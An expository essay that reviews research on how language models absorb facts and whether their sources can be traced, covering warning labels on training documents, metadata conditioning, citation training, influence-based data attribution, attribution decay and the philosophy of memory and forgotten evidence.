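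Mayne and colleagues attribute the result to a training bias towards treating claims as true. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions about the claim, with answers that never affirmed it. The model learned to deny the claim and predicted the documents just as well as a model that believed it. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly. A model can therefore learn both the text and the warning, but ordinary training does not keep it in that state. Mayne and colleagues do not establish where the bias comes from.

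In a short experiment not included in the paper, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to reply with the whole document. They excluded the paragraph from the loss. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, even though the document still treated it as true. This is probably because the model could predict the document from the paragraph without storing the claim in its weights.

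Models trained on many novels still identify Harry Potter as fictional, so some readers of the paper doubted that the effect could be common. But many other documents describe Harry Potter as the hero of a book series, which is more like a negation within the sentence than a warning at the top of a page. Mayne and colleagues also found that when half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, models rejected the more outrageous claims.

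Another objection is that fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one false claim is unlike ordinary training. A normal batch also contains true reports of who won the race, so a model can predict all the text well only by learning which contexts go with which version. Nobody has shown whether the effect would persist under those conditions. The experiments also trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, rather than the whole model. Changing the adapter's size made little difference, but training all the weights might give a different result.

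Belief may also sometimes be a reasonable response to a denial. If a newspaper prints page after page denying that a minister took a bribe, readers may suspect that the minister did. This could explain why repeated denials might raise belief a little. It can't explain why a model would learn from "Ed Sheeran did not win" but not from a warning that the story of his win is false, since both give a reader the same reason for suspicion.

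The effect may also occur outside the laboratory. Publishers often mark a retracted scientific paper with a short notice at the top, much like the warnings in the experiment. In some early tests by the same team, models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. These tests are hard to interpret because the models may also have been trained on copies without the notice.

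Penman found the same problem in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After training on documents with warnings, it identified a claim as fictional in only about 9 percent of answers. Penman then removed the warnings and used a separate network, Goggles, which learned to adjust the gradients so that the model learned both a document's content and that the document was fiction. The model then identified claims as fictional in about 91 percent of answers.

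Another version of Goggles taught the model that a specific organisation, the safety research group Redwood Research, had planted the document as a test. The model named Redwood as the source in 79 percent of the answers in which it rejected the claim about the dentist. It did so in only 10 percent of the answers about Ed Sheeran, where fewer questions mentioned the claim, and never when answering neutral questions.

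A model's weights can therefore store a fact together with its source, if training puts both there. But Goggles applies the same label to every document that passes through it, and each new label takes about 12 hours of training on 16 specialised processors. Someone also has to know during training which documents need the label, and the engineer's publisher didn't discover the errors in its torque tables until years later.

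### Putting the source before the text

Developers can also label each training document with its source, without judging whether the source is reliable. Experiments with invented biographies suggest that this can greatly affect how much a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), seven-eighths of the training text was junk: biographies of so many different people that a model could learn almost nothing about any of them. The other eighth repeated each of its biographies 100 times. The junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by up to a factor of 20, but only by a factor of two if every useful biography began with the same special token.

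Nobody told the models what the token meant, so they must have learned to give more weight to text that followed it. But the token marked facts that were repeated often, which need not be true. If a forum's users often repeated a false claim as a prank, the models could learn to give more weight to that forum's text in the same way.

Gao and colleagues tried the idea on real web pages by putting each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 percent of training. They left the domain name out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

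Replacing each real domain name with its own random string made no difference. The benefit apparently came from marking which pages belonged together, rather than from the meaning of the names. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to favour useful sources or only learns to sort text into groups, without learning which groups are better.

A domain name can still change the model's answers after training. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9 percent when the address of a trivia site came before each question, but 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model has learned to predict the kind of text found at a given source. It wasn't trained to infer the source from the text, because the domain name always came first and was not part of the loss.

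Fan and colleagues put information about a document after its text instead of before it, and included that information in the loss. A model trained this way to predict each document's quality score became very accurate. Putting the web address last improved general performance less than putting it first, but the model had to learn to predict the address from the text. Work on training models to cite their documents also puts the source after the text.

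Later studies have found limits to the benefits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested three kinds of information and found that only full web addresses sped up learning. Models trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Fan and colleagues got a similar speed-up from detailed quality scores. They also found that the domain name and the rest of the address each helped less than the full address. Final scores differed only slightly, averaging 47.7 percent with full addresses and 46.7 percent with ordinary training.

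Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether source information helps a model choose between facts that are true in different places. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. They put the web address, country and continent before each news article in training, then asked the same questions about pairs of countries. Their larger model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1 percent of pairs, compared with 21.4 percent for a model given such information only when it answered the questions. The address alone provided most of the benefit in predicting text, so a model can make some use of a source even when nobody labels it as good or bad.

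Putting this information first can also have a drawback. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2025), it helps with tasks that have long prompts but not with short ones, because the model becomes worse at inferring the kind of text from a small sample. The engineer's colleague would probably ask a short question without a web address in front of it.

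Some developers of large models nevertheless use the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes adding a line before each training example that gives its type, language, subject area and source. Ordinary training therefore sometimes includes the source, but a model trained this way may still be unable to report it later.

### When a source earns a reputation

A source's past reliability can affect what a model later learns from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving two made-up sources different records of reliability. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, as in the experiment on training order, and wrote definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each with one of two random tags that stood for its source.

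In the first stage, they fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on these definitions and on separate questions and answers about the same people. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second tag always disagreed. For instance, if a definition with the first tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new people, some with each tag, but without any questions or answers about them. The model then answered test questions about these new people more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag.

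The tags were random strings, so the model must have learned in the first stage which ones marked reliable definitions. It predicted both kinds of definition equally well in training, but used the reliable ones more when answering questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

The effect was small, and the model also learned something from definitions with the unreliable tag. The effect appeared only in models with at least a billion weights and weakened with larger batches. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. All the data was artificial, so real handbooks and forums may have less or more influence.

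The researchers also made the tags less consistent, so that 95 percent of the definitions with the first tag were true and 95 percent of those with the second were false. The model then learned more from the first tag's false definitions than from the second tag's true ones. An error in a generally reliable handbook could similarly influence a model more than a correct figure on an unreliable forum.

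With the reliable tag, the correction that helped the model predict a definition was closer in direction to the one that would help it answer questions about the same person. The researchers' best explanation is that learning the definition therefore also improved the answers. The similarity was weaker with the unreliable tag, but the researchers could not establish why.

The model in this experiment responded to the tags, whereas the model in *Negation Neglect* ignored explicit warnings. This may be because hundreds of examples in the first stage showed that one tag went with useful definitions and the other did not, while training included no such examples for the warnings. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn what to do with them, but their small-scale attempt to teach a model this had mixed results.

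Finally, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the tags could be recovered from the model's activations after the first stage. They asked the model questions about people whose definitions it had seen and trained probes to identify which tag each definition had carried. The probes failed when the tag had come before the random string, as in the main experiment, but succeeded when the string had come first, perhaps because the model had then learned to predict the tag from the string.

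The probes could detect only simple patterns, so a trace of the source may remain even where they failed. But their failure suggests that a source the model cannot recall later can still affect how strongly it learns a claim. If the handbook had a good reputation at the time of training, the model may have learned the figure of 85 more firmly for that reason, yet be unable to name the handbook.

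## Can anyone tell where a model learned a fact?

The easiest way to find out where a model learned a fact is to ask it, but the answer is often wrong. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects results from earlier studies of language models that gave references without searching for them. The models fabricated 86 percent of their references in one study and 91 percent in another. Of the references that were real, models misattributed between 24 and 46 percent. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well invent fewer references, but they still produce references in the same way.

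A model writes a reference the same way it writes anything else, by predicting likely tokens. If someone asks where the torque figure of 85 comes from, the likely tokens are the name of a well-known handbook, a plausible publisher and a year. The reference will probably be right if the figure and the title often appeared together in the training text. If they didn't, the model can still produce something that looks like a reference.

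People also reconstruct their sources, as the source-monitoring framework describes, but they usually have more evidence. The engineer may remember a column of printed numbers or a green cover from reading that particular book. A model that predicts a title from the claim alone is more like someone who has forgotten everything about the source and names the newspaper most likely to have printed the statement.

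Such guesses succeed only when the source is predictable. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, three worked examples and then asked it to answer questions with citations but without a search tool. Of its citations, 23 percent were right for questions based on Wikipedia and none were right for questions based on scientific papers. A Wikipedia article's title is usually the name of the thing the question is about, whereas a paper's title is hard to guess. GPT-4.1 also scored zero on ordinary web pages, but many of those pages had no usable title and the researchers had another language model make one up, so that result means little.

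### Training a model to cite

If ordinary training doesn't connect facts with their sources, developers can try to add the connection. Khalifa and colleagues gave every training document an identifier and continued training an existing model on the documents and identifiers together. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and follow each answer with the identifier of a supporting document. The fine-tuning questions covered only half of the documents, and the main test was whether the model could cite the other half, whose identifiers it had read but never practised citing.

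The 100,000 documents were short collections of facts about invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document, so every question had one right source. A document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". When TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, answered a question correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3 percent of the time.

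A surname in the question reveals part of such an identifier, so the model might have been guessing from it. Khalifa and colleagues checked this by comparing questions about different people with the same surname, and found that the model's ten most likely identifiers hardly overlapped. They also replaced the identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, which can't be guessed from the question. The model was still right 39.8 percent of the time, so it had evidently stored a connection between individual facts and arbitrary labels.

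When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite documents outside its practice set. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate the identifier with the whole document, whereas a question contains only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this, but it lengthened the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A solution with smaller drawbacks was to put the identifier at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document after its answer, until it reached the identifier. The model also had to see each document several times with its sentences in a different order. Repeating a fact in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

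Tracing facts to real documents is much harder. Huang and colleagues continued training Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on a mixture of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that it could not have seen before. Putting the title at the end of each passage helped little, as did repeating it after every fact. The model had mostly learned to connect titles with exact passages, but real questions seldom repeat a document's wording.

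They therefore trained the model on a large amount of extra generated text, a method they call Active Indexing. Some of this text consisted of questions that named a document and required facts from it, such as when the White House was built according to a particular article. The rest consisted of answers that combined information from several documents and cited a title after each statement. The first kind trained the model to recall facts from a given source, and the second trained it to name the source of a given fact. The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct.

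| Documents behind the questions | GPT-4.1, no extra training | Qwen, titles at the end | Qwen, Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 23.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 0.0 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.0 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | not tested | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is a little unfair, because the researchers could restrict only Qwen to titles that existed. Even so, a small model trained to cite did better than a much more knowledgeable one without that training. Guessing from the title doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate experiment on the invented documents, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely each resembled the question and answer, and the right title came 208th on average. Even in the group where the titles helped least, 40 percent of citations were right.

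Another of their tests distinguishes retaining some trace of a source from being able to report it. They gave models trained on the invented documents either a document's full text or only a question and the model's own answer, and asked for the title. After training on many repetitions of the documents with their titles, one model named the right title for 74.6 percent of the full texts but only 6 percent of its own answers. With Active Indexing, the figures were 95.2 and 54.2 percent.

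A correct citation doesn't prove that the cited document taught the model the fact. Qwen already knew a great deal about the world before these experiments, so the extra training will often have attached a Wikipedia title to something it had learned elsewhere. The invented documents avoid this problem because Qwen couldn't have learned their contents elsewhere, but that isn't true of most facts. When a fact appears in many places, a model trained to cite learns to name a document that supports it. This is useful for checking the fact, but the model may have learned it from a different document.

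The method is also expensive. Active Indexing added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained, and the citations kept improving as the researchers added more. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would help readers verify an answer, but it would be less useful for finding out what a model learned from bad sources, since the prank post about the flange bolt would get no label.

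### Document or memory?

A model might do better at the simpler question of whether an answer came from a document in its context or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* tested three explanations of how models report this, using four open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. A model might look at the document again, judge whether the answer fits what it knows, or rely on a trace of how it produced the answer. The paper found that the model's report depends on such a trace, a state left over from answering.

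In one test, a model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". Normally, it would then have reported that the answer came from the document. Before asking for the report, the researchers deleted the document from the model's cache or replaced it with an irrelevant sentence. None of the four models tested ever changed its report after such an edit, although they could quote the replacement sentence when asked, so they were not rereading the document to decide what to report.

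The researchers then took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one after reading that Paris is the capital and one after reading a sentence about snow. They copied the cached values for the question and answer from the first run into the second. The model then attributed its answer to the document, even though the document was about snow. In all four models, the reported source matched the copied values every time. Both runs had the same answer, so the models couldn't have chosen the source by checking whether the answer fitted their knowledge.

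This state is also linked to which source the model uses. When the researchers shifted the same cached values in the two smaller models mid-answer, between 51 and 85 percent of answers switched from the document to memory or vice versa, against the model's instructions. At least for short factual questions like these, a model's report about its source is therefore more than a plausible story made up afterwards.

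The experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right, because the researchers counted only runs in which the model gave the answer and the original report they expected. They did this to find out what produced the report. When the document and the model's knowledge agree, a report of "document" may also mean only that the document was available.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal values with and without a Wikipedia passage, and trained a classifier to tell from the difference whether the passage had been in the training data. They took the idea from reality monitoring, the part of human source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. Across nine models, the classifier scored 0.84 on average, where 0.5 is guessing, while methods based on how predictable the passage was scored at most 0.60.

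The classifier may have picked up differences between older and newer articles, because the familiar passages dated from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after February 2018. It also failed on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues point out that it detects only whether a model was trained on a passage. A model can be trained on a passage and still take its answer from the copy in its prompt.

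Even a perfect report of this kind would not show whether a fact came from the handbook or the prank post, since facts from both would count as the model's own knowledge.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Someone with access to the training data can investigate where a model learned a fact without relying on the model's report. Methods for doing this are called training data attribution. Some search for documents that support the answer, and others estimate influence, which is how much the model's output would change if a document had been missing from training.

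The obvious way to measure influence is to leave the document out, train the model again and compare the results. For a large model this is far too expensive to do even once, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. Suppose training takes one step of size $\eta$ on a document $z$. The loss on the right answer to a question $q$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

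If the two gradients point in a similar direction, the step that helped the model predict the document also helped it answer the question. A method called TracIn adds up the dot products of these gradients over the steps at which the model trained on the document. In practice, it uses a few copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Influence functions instead estimate what would happen to the fully trained model if the document counted slightly more:

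$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A negative value means that training more heavily on the document would lower the loss on the question. The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes with the model's weights, and it accounts for how the rest of the training data would limit the change in those weights. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion times a billion entries, so every practical method uses a rough approximation.

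These estimates also depend on what the developer kept. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often have only the finished model. They can then measure how sensitive that model is to each training example, which is different from measuring what happened during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and even change sign as a model learns, and confirms this in a toy model. A document that mattered a great deal early in training may therefore look unimportant at the end.

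Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) were the first to test such methods systematically on facts, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They chose facts that the language model mT5 could not produce, fine-tuned it on sentences stating them, and checked whether each method could identify those sentences. They compared the methods with BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model and ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

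BM25 did best, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that a right sentence always came first and 0.5 that it always came second. The best combination of methods that did use the model scored 0.68, even though it only had to rank a shortlist that was certain to include the right sentences. Gradients did better than BM25 on invented facts about numbered entities, with a perfect score against 0.88. The researchers had written the names of these entities in several ways to make word matching less effective.

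Akyürek and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on real facts. The model had already been trained on all of Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned some of the facts and had little left to learn from the new sentences. The influence may also have been spread across similar statements elsewhere in the training data, so that each gave only a weak signal.

Later work showed that the two kinds of method were finding different things. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed a gradient method called TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data. For each of 5,415 facts, they took the ten passages that each method ranked highest, checked whether those passages stated the fact, and measured how much one more training step on each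 passage raised the probability of the right answer.

At finding passages that stated the fact, BM25 scored 0.69 and TrackStar 0.34, on the same scale as before. But TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect than sentences the dataset listed as stating the fact.

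The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. It also correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, but the top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model has learned little about someone, it may guess from associations, such as the one between a first name and a nationality. In that case, the model may have guessed correctly without any document having taught it the fact.

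The measure of influence somewhat favours TrackStar, which ranks passages by their gradients in the finished model, because the test takes a training step along those gradients. The test also adds a passage to a finished model, which may not have the same effect as removing it from the original training. Chang and colleagues chose this test because retraining was infeasible. They also found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between influence and support may be narrower in today's much larger models.

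For the flange bolt, a search for support would return pages that give the torque as 85. An influence estimate might return those pages along with tables for similar bolts, or pages that happen to repeat the number 85 many times. If the publisher withdraws the handbook, someone could use the search results to find the pages that need correcting, but would need the influence estimate for any evidence of why the model answers 85.

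### Searching all of the training data

Estimating influence still takes a lot of computing resources. TrackStar's index of 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes, and recent models train on far more text than that. Exact matching takes far less. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that compares an answer from one of the OLMo models with all of that model's training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The comparison takes about four and a half seconds.

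The tool is so fast because it sorts the training text in advance. It lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow, so it can look up any phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Starting from each point in the model's answer, it finds the longest phrase that occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the phrases that are long or made of unusual words and fetches up to ten documents for each. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found documents with that exact phrase and, for many of them, the address of the original web page.

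This helps a reader judge whether a claim comes from a reputable source, but Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer or even supports it. Thousands of documents may contain the same phrase, in which case the tool shows ten at random. The tool also needs the complete training data, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for OLMo but most developers don't release for their models.

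Exact matching works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with the variables renamed. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares fingerprints of the code, because the new names split the text into short pieces that also appeared in many other programs. BM25 doesn't need exact phrases but has a similar weakness. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that paraphrasing the queries made BM25's results much worse. For one query about a media company's audience, the second result contradicted the claim and the third was unrelated.

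Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test that makes such shortcuts less useful. They used language models to write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist. They trained nine open-weight models on the articles and recorded the models' answers to short questions about them. An attribution method then had to find the article behind each answer. The collection also included decoys, which kept an article's topic, names and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A method that looks only for similar text will rank the decoys highly.

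The researchers also disguised the questions, for instance by putting them in a role-play, surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking them indirectly. They compared eleven existing search methods with their own ranker, which they trained on 80 percent of the articles and tested on the rest. The table shows how often a correct document was among the first ten results, averaged over the nine models.

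| Form of the question | Best existing method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Words replaced by others | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The trained ranker is clearly better, but the results are modest. This should be an easy case, because the auditor has a complete list of a few thousand candidates and the models could not have learned these facts anywhere else. The ranker still misses the source of nearly a quarter of the answers to plain questions and more than four fifths of the answers to indirect ones.

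It is also unclear how much the models' internal values contribute. The trained ranker could use both these values and the text, and its advantage was greatest for the larger models. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models hold more recoverable information about their sources. But they also tested a simpler method that combined internal values with text search and needed no training, and about 96 percent of the benefit of combining the two came from the text search. The internal values helped most when the researchers had replaced the words of the question.

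Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, but caution that it does not prove the document caused the answer. This distinction matters a great deal for a torque figure that appears in a handbook, a forum post and three catalogues, but hardly at all for FakeWiki, because the researchers know where its facts came from.

### When no single document is responsible

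Many facts appear in thousands of documents, and then there may be no single source to find. The toy model, whose single weight reached $1 - 0.9^n$ after $n$ readings of the claim about the bolt, shows why. If the model read the claim only once, removing that reading would take the weight from 0.1 to 0. If it read the claim 100 times, removing one reading would change the weight by

$$0.9^{99} - 0.9^{100} \approx 0.000003$$

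This is true of every reading, including the first. The first time the model read the claim, the weight rose by 0.1, more than at any later reading. A method that credits each document with the change at its own step would therefore rank the first document as the most important. But without that document, the later readings would have raised the weight to almost the same value, so the model didn't need it, or any other particular document, to learn the fact.

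The gradient has also almost vanished by the end of training, because the weight is so close to 1. Methods that examine only the finished model will find little trace of any of the 100 documents. Chang and colleagues saw something similar. When a fact appeared more than 10,000 times in the training data, fewer of the most influential passages stated it, although errors in the list of facts explain part of the drop.

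Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured the same problem directly in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. To avoid retraining a model for every missing picture, they built each generator by averaging the predictions of several smaller models trained on different, overlapping parts of the data. They removed a training picture's influence by dropping every component trained on it. They had divided the data so that at least one remaining component had been trained on each of the other pictures. They then regenerated the image from the same noise and measured how much it had changed.

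For each generated image, the researchers recorded the largest change that removing any one training picture could cause. This change shrank as the training set grew from 256 pictures to 162,770, a pattern they call attribution decay. The pattern also held when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. In a version with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whatever they removed.

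Dai and Gifford tested whether removing one picture matters less in a larger collection only because it is a smaller share of the whole. They divided a dataset of handwritten digits into 96 parts and removed one whole part at a time, so that the share removed stayed the same at every size. The effect of each removal still shrank as the dataset grew. To check that their unusual design wasn't responsible, they also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models with and without particular pictures, although they could do this only for sets of 256 and 1,024 pictures.

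The study also shows that the training example most similar to an output may have had little effect on it. A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When the researchers removed all of Jones's work, the generator produced nearly the same image. Similarly, an auditor who finds the torque figure in a handbook could be wrong to conclude that the model learned it there.

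Dai and Gifford did not test language models. They suspect that attribution decays because large collections repeat the same useful features in many places. Since that is a property of the data, they expect the same decay in other kinds of model. The results on common facts in text fit this conjecture, but it should apply much less to rare facts. If a torque value appears only in one handbook, a model that knows it must have learned it there, just as the models trained on FakeWiki could have learned its facts only from FakeWiki. Image generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and Dai and Gifford accept that such copies can still have an identifiable source.

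They also limit their conclusion to removing one picture, person or artist at a time, and removing larger groups may still have a clear effect. Suppose that 100 web pages copied the torque figure of 85 from the handbook. Removing any one page, or even the handbook itself, would change almost nothing, yet without the publisher's mistake nothing would have led the model to answer 85. To discover this, an auditor would have to remove the handbook and every page that copied it at the same time. The auditor couldn't identify those pages from the model's weights or by searching for similar text, since a page that copied the figure looks the same as one whose author tested the bolt. The auditor would have to identify the copies from dates, citations or shared misprints.

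## Does a belief stay justified after its source is forgotten?

People usually keep a belief much longer than the evidence for it. *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise, 2017) gives the example of Frise's belief that fainting goats exist, which seems justified even though Frise can't recall learning it. The problem of forgotten evidence is to explain how such a belief can still be justified. Philosophers have worked on it with human memory in mind, and they disagree mainly about whether justification depends on a belief's history or only on the believer's present state.

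Alvin Goldman set out the problem in 1999 with two cases, which Feldman and Conee quote and answer in *Internalism Defended* (2001). In the first, Sally reads about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times* and comes to believe that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and she has since come across no other evidence for or against it. Goldman judges that her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it. The second case is the same except that Sally read about broccoli in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid Goldman assumes is unreliable. He judges that this belief is not justified.

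Sally can't tell which of the two cases she is in. She would be equally confident and give the same reasons in either. If Goldman is right about both cases, her justification depends on where she got the belief, which she can't remember. The same is true of the engineer who read 85 in a reputable handbook and the one who picked it up from a prank post.

### What preservationists claim

Most philosophers of memory have answered with preservationism, which Frise describes as an orthodoxy that nobody had challenged in more than forty years. Frise formulates it roughly as follows: if a person forms a justified belief that $p$ at time $t_1$, and memory retains a belief that $p$ until a later time $t_2$, then the person's belief that $p$ at $t_2$ is prima facie justified by way of memory.

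This is a modest claim, because the justification is only prima facie. The principle also covers only beliefs that were justified to begin with, so it implies that Sally's belief is justified if she read the newspaper, but implies nothing about her belief if she read the tabloid. It leaves open how much justification remains. David Owens thinks at least as much remains as at the start, while Michael Huemer thinks it declines because memory has had more time to go wrong. According to Frise's 2023 survey, others object that someone who forgets excellent evidence must lose some justification. A preservationist can accept this as long as some justification remains.

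Preservationism may also explain why people's beliefs stay justified when they aren't thinking about them. While the engineer eats lunch, none of her thoughts or experiences supports the torque figure, but it would be odd if her belief became unjustified until she next thought about it. Philosophers call this the problem of stored beliefs. It differs from the problem of forgotten evidence because people can remember their evidence for a belief they aren't thinking about, and can think about a belief whose evidence they have forgotten.

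Some philosophers use the name "preservationism" for a different claim, that memory never creates justification and can only pass on what perception, testimony or reasoning supplied. Frise calls this anti-generativism. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, since memory might both preserve the justification of old beliefs and create justification for new ones, or it might do neither. Other philosophers use the name for the two-sided claim that justified beliefs stay justified and unjustified beliefs stay unjustified. Frise points out that most attacks on "preservationism" had targeted one of these other claims. Matthew McGrath, for instance, rejects the two-sided claim but holds a view that entails preservationism in Frise's sense.

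### Why memory might keep justification

Tyler Burge argues from the fact that reasoning takes time. Someone who reaches the last line of a long proof is no longer thinking about what supported the third line. "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory", Burge wrote in 1993. Burge held that memory preserves the support for earlier steps while the reasoner works on later ones, and that without this no long argument could justify its conclusion.

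This shows that justification can't depend only on what a person is thinking at the moment, but not that it depends on the past, since the earlier steps may still be in the reasoner's memory. Frise's survey describes a case by Thomas Kelly that addresses this gap. Two storekeepers are counting bolts. One has 17 boxes of five and correctly works out that there are 85. The other has 16 boxes of five, makes a mistake and also gets 85. Both then forget everything except the total, so their minds are now alike in every relevant way. Kelly finds it plausible that only the one who reasoned correctly is justified, in which case the difference must lie in the past. But anyone who thinks Sally's belief is justified even if it came from the tabloid will probably think the same of the careless storekeeper's, so the case is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't already think history matters.

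Goldman bases preservationism on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Memory isn't a source of new facts, so it would be unfair to judge it by how many of the beliefs it returns are true. Goldman instead asks whether memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to return true beliefs when given true ones. If a justified belief enters a conditionally reliable process, the belief that comes out is also justified.

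Suppose 90 percent of what Sally learns from the newspaper is true, but only 30 percent of what she learns from the tabloid is. Suppose also that her memory keeps 95 percent of true beliefs intact and never turns a false belief into a true one. Then about 86 percent of the beliefs she retains from the newspaper will be true, compared with about 29 percent of those from the tabloid. Her memory works equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how accurate the sources were.

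Reliabilism gives preservationism less independent support than one might expect. Frise notes that Goldman finds preservationism more obvious than reliabilism and uses it to argue for reliabilism. Someone who doubts preservationism therefore has some reason to doubt that argument. Reliabilism's support for preservationism also depends on human memory being conditionally reliable. Reliabilists think it is, but they can accept that preservationism would be false if memory regularly corrupted what it stored.

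Gilbert Harman and McGrath defend epistemic conservatism, the view that believing something gives a person a prima facie reason to go on believing it. McGrath treats beliefs in memory that don't rest on other beliefs as justified unless there is reason to doubt them. Conservatism entails preservationism, because if having held a belief a moment ago is enough to give someone a prima facie reason to keep it, then having held it with justification is also enough.

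Critics of conservatism object that it gives people too much justification. If the engineer still believes the figure and also vividly remembers it, she seems to have two sources of justification, the remembering and her earlier belief. But it would be strange if she became more justified just by calling the figure to mind. McGrath replies that two sufficient causes of a belief need not justify it more than one would. Ted Poston avoids the problem by holding that past belief supplies a reason only when the believer has no evidence either way.

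Goldman and McGrath are both preservationists, but they disagree about whether Sally's belief from the tabloid is justified after she forgets its source. Goldman thinks the belief's bad origin still matters. For a conservative, Sally's past belief is a reason to keep believing, and nothing defeats that reason once she has forgotten everything that counted against the belief.

### Looking only at the present

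Feldman and Conee hold a time-slice theory, on which a person's justification at a given time depends only on how things are at that time. The past can matter indirectly, by leaving evidence behind, but evidence that has completely disappeared no longer counts. They are also internalists, so they think the present facts that matter are all in the person's mind.

Feldman and Conee offer two explanations of why Sally's belief about broccoli is justified if she read it in the newspaper. The simpler one is that she recalls it vividly and confidently. This suits internalists who think that only conscious states can justify a belief. The other is that Sally probably has plenty of other evidence for it. People often say that vegetables are healthy, nothing else she believes counts against it, and she knows that she is generally right about this sort of thing. Feldman and Conee doubt that her belief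 would be justified if she had neither this evidence nor any reason to trust her memory.

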